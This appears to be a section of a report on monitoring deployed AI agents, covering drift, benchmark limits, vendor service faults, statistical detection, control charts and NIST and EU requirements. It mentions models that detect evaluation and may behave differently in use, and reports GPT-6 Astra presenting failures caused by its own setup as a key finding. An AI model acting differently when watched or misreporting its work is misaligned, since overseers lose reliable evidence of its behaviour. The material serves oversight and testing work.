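An agent's success rate can change after release because the requests change, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 98% of simple claims and 80% of claims that involve a travel agency. In March, one claim in ten involves an agency, so the overall success rate is 96.2%. In July, a strike grounds many package-holiday flights and the share rises to four in ten. The overall rate falls to 90.8%, although the agent handles each kind of claim as well as before. If the testers recorded results by type, the airline can predict this fall, but it can't predict the effect of a kind of claim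 that did not exist in March, such as one under a new compensation law.

An agent's tools also change after release. A booking system might start returning prices in another currency, and the agent might then pay the wrong amount. Robustness tests give some warning of this, but only for changes the testers thought of. The provider may also update the model without renaming it, or the provider's servers may develop a fault.

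Models that can tell when they are being tested may behave differently in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that some models have detected when they were under evaluation. Tests built from real requests should be harder for a model to recognise than tests built from invented ones.

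### Benchmark scores and real work

A company that relies on published benchmarks instead of its own tests takes a bigger risk. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models that same month on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

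Epoch had published a similar test of earlier models in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe its design. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the planning of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help. Epoch then graded the work by the criteria it would use for an employee.

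The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these points on average. But Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so the success rate was effectively zero.

That zero is imprecise because it comes from only 11 tasks. If they were a random sample of Epoch's work, the 95% Wilson interval would run up to 26%. The sample was not random, because Epoch had removed the basic chart task once Fable 5.1 could do it. The set is therefore a good record of what models still can't do, but it understates how much of Epoch's work they can do. One attempt per task also gives no information about consistency.

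The individual failures help explain why high benchmark scores did not carry over. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. A typical benchmark would have fixed the token budget in advance, and an automatic grader might have passed the chart if its numbers were right.

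Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found the same limit in three benchmarks designed to resemble paid work. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark. An index can still help a company decide which models to try first, but it compares models with one another, so a score of 174 doesn't show whether a particular piece of work will be good enough to use.

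### Services that changed after release

A company that tests an AI service on its own work may still find that the service changes afterwards. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this problem, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what guessing would achieve if half the numbers were prime. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. GPT-4 declined partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when prompted to, so a prompt that works on one version may fail on the next.

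A service can also get worse when nobody has updated the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Cause | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers | September 4 |
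| Corrupted output | From August 25, some servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Lost tokens | In late August, new code exposed a bug in a compiler | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of the choice | September 4 |

The tokens were lost because Anthropic's chips calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model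 configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far worse service than average. On Google Cloud, the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests, so two companies using the same model could have had quite different experiences.

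Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation. A test on a separate machine could not have found the misrouting. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

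OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no conclusive large fault and blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. This time the models and servers were working properly, and the problem was in the software around the model. One change, made on March 26, was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of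 Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected different users at different times, so their reports varied widely. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20.

A dated model version would protect a customer from an unexpected change like GPT-4's in 2023, but not from the faults of 2025, which were in the servers. The faults of April 2026 would have affected an airline that used the vendor's finished agent, but not one that wrote its own agent software and accessed the model directly.

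### How to detect a change

The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of test requests with known answers and rerun it on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, records ChatGPT's answers to the same questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. Because the requests stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the system or the grading. The test requests should go through the same servers as customers' requests, at varied times of day. A fixed set can't reveal changes in what customers ask, so staff also need to grade a fresh random sample of live requests.

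With too few test runs, an operator can miss a drop in reliability or see one that hasn't happened. Suppose the refund agent's success rate is normally 95%, and the airline wants to notice if it falls to 90%. In 20 test runs, the airline can expect an average of one failure at 95% and two at 90%. An alarm set to go off at two or more failures would catch the fall 61% of the time, but it would also go off 26% of the time when nothing had changed.

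A standard formula gives the number of runs needed:

n = [(a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old success rate and p₁ is the new one. The constant a sets the rate of false alarms (1.645 for 5%), and b sets the chance of catching a real fall (0.84 for 80%). For a fall from 95% to 90%, the part in square brackets is (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.3) / 0.05, or about 12.2, and its square is about 150.

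The airline needs slightly more runs than the formula gives, because the formula is an approximation and failures come in whole numbers. With 180 runs and an alarm at 15 failures, there is a 3.7% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detecting the fall. At 50 cents a run, each round would cost $90. If the airline had to estimate the old rate from an earlier round of the same size, it would need about 340 runs in each round.

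Smaller falls are much harder to detect. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered a 95% success rate only to 94.2%, even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. Detecting that fall would take about 5,300 runs by the same formula. A check for a specific symptom can find a fault in fewer runs. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters, and a single Thai word in an answer to an English question is enough to justify investigating.

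Consistency also makes changes easier to detect. The formula assumes every run has the same chance of failure. If an agent always solves the same 171 of 180 test requests and always fails the other nine, a single new failure is a sign that something has changed. If it has a 5% chance of failing on each request, new failures appear in every round and are only weak evidence of a change.

### Testing word probabilities

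If the provider returns the model's word probabilities, the airline may need far fewer requests to detect a change. A right-or-wrong grade changes only when the answer flips, but the probabilities can move well before that. Suppose the probability of "approve" as the first word has averaged 0.90 for one test request, with a standard deviation of 0.01 because of rounding and server load. If the probability drops to 0.84, six standard deviations below the average, something has probably changed, even though the agent still approves the claim.

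To combine evidence from many requests, the tester can use a permutation test:

1. Record each request's probability ten times in a week when the system is working well, and ten times in the week under test.
2. For each request, find the difference between the two weekly averages. Add up the sizes of these differences, ignoring their direction.
3. Shuffle each request's 20 readings at random between the two weeks and calculate the total again. Repeat this thousands of times.
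4. Count how often a shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in only 1% of shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same method works for other features of the output, such as message length or the share of claims the agent approves. It needs no answer key, but it shows only that the outputs have changed, so someone still has to check whether they have got worse.

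### Control charts

Testing more often produces more false alarms. If the airline ran its 180 tests every day and raised an alarm at 15 failures, it could expect about 14 false alarms a year. Factory engineers limit false alarms with a control chart. They plot each day's result around a centre line, which marks the normal rate, and investigate only if a result is more than a set distance from the line, usually three standard errors.

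For the refund agent, the centre line is a failure rate of 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 180), or 1.6 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 9.9%. The chart therefore raises an alarm when there are at least 18 failures in a day. This threshold reduces false alarms to one or two a year but slows the response to real changes. If the failure rate rose to 10%, the chart would have a 54% chance of raising an alarm on the first day and a 90% chance of raising one within three days.

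A smaller decline might stay under the limit for weeks. A cumulative sum chart can detect it by adding up small excesses. The tester picks a reference number, such as 13.5, halfway between the nine failures expected at a 95% success rate and the 18 expected at 90%. Each day, the tester subtracts 13.5 from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it turns negative. Three days with 16, 15 and 17 failures would not trigger the ordinary chart, but the total would climb from zero to 2.5, 4 and then 7.5. The tester investigates once the total passes a chosen limit.

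### How many alarms are real

To find the individual customers an agent has failed, an operator needs a monitor, such as a probe on the model's hidden states, that scores every live request. But when errors are rare, most of the monitor's alarms will be false.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests and gets 1% of them wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. That is 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are for wrong answers. The table shows results for the same monitor at other error rates.

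| Wrong answers | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

As the agent improves, each alarm is less likely to indicate a real problem. If staff find that 98 out of 100 alarms are false, they may stop reading them carefully.

A monitor can still be worth having when only 14% of its alarms are real. Staff who checked the 575 flagged requests would find 80 errors, compared with about six in 575 requests picked at random. To make most alarms real, the airline would have to reduce false alarms. If the monitor flagged only 0.5% of correct answers and still caught 80% of the wrong ones, 62% of its alarms would be real.

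The number of alarms is a poor measure of drift, however. If the agent's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the monitor would raise 650 alarms instead of 575, and a manager could easily mistake that increase for ordinary variation.

### What practitioners lack

These methods assume that the operator has a known normal rate, correct answers for at least some requests, and complete records. Practitioners told NIST that they often lack these. For NIST AI 800-4, a report released in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the findings from the workshops and papers by theme into six categories of monitoring.

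| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are its refund decisions still right? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across the infrastructure? | Do all the servers respond in time? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Do customers understand why a claim failed? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can someone trick it into paying a false claim? |
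| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does it respect passengers' legal rights? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of travellers lose out? |

Rao and colleagues separate gaps (areas that have had too little attention) from barriers (known obstacles). Under functionality, the gaps include baselines (the normal rate) and thresholds (the size of change that should prompt action). The barriers include detecting drift and the lack of good sets of correct answers. One paper they quote says that labels for live data are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The airline may learn that it wrongly refused a claim only if the customer complains, and a customer who is overpaid may never mention it.

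Scattered logs are another barrier. A single refund may leave records with the company that runs the model, in the airline's agent software, in the booking system and at a bank. Someone has to match them all to find out why a payment was wrong. Privacy rules can make this harder, as they did for Anthropic's engineers.

Across all six categories, participants wanted trusted guidelines on methods and tools. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, also lists how often to monitor as an open question. The work is a survey of opinion and literature that did not test any monitoring method, so it can show which problems practitioners recognise but not how much harm each one causes.

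### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some monitoring compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A refund agent would probably not be in this class. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum figure, but the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

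Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.
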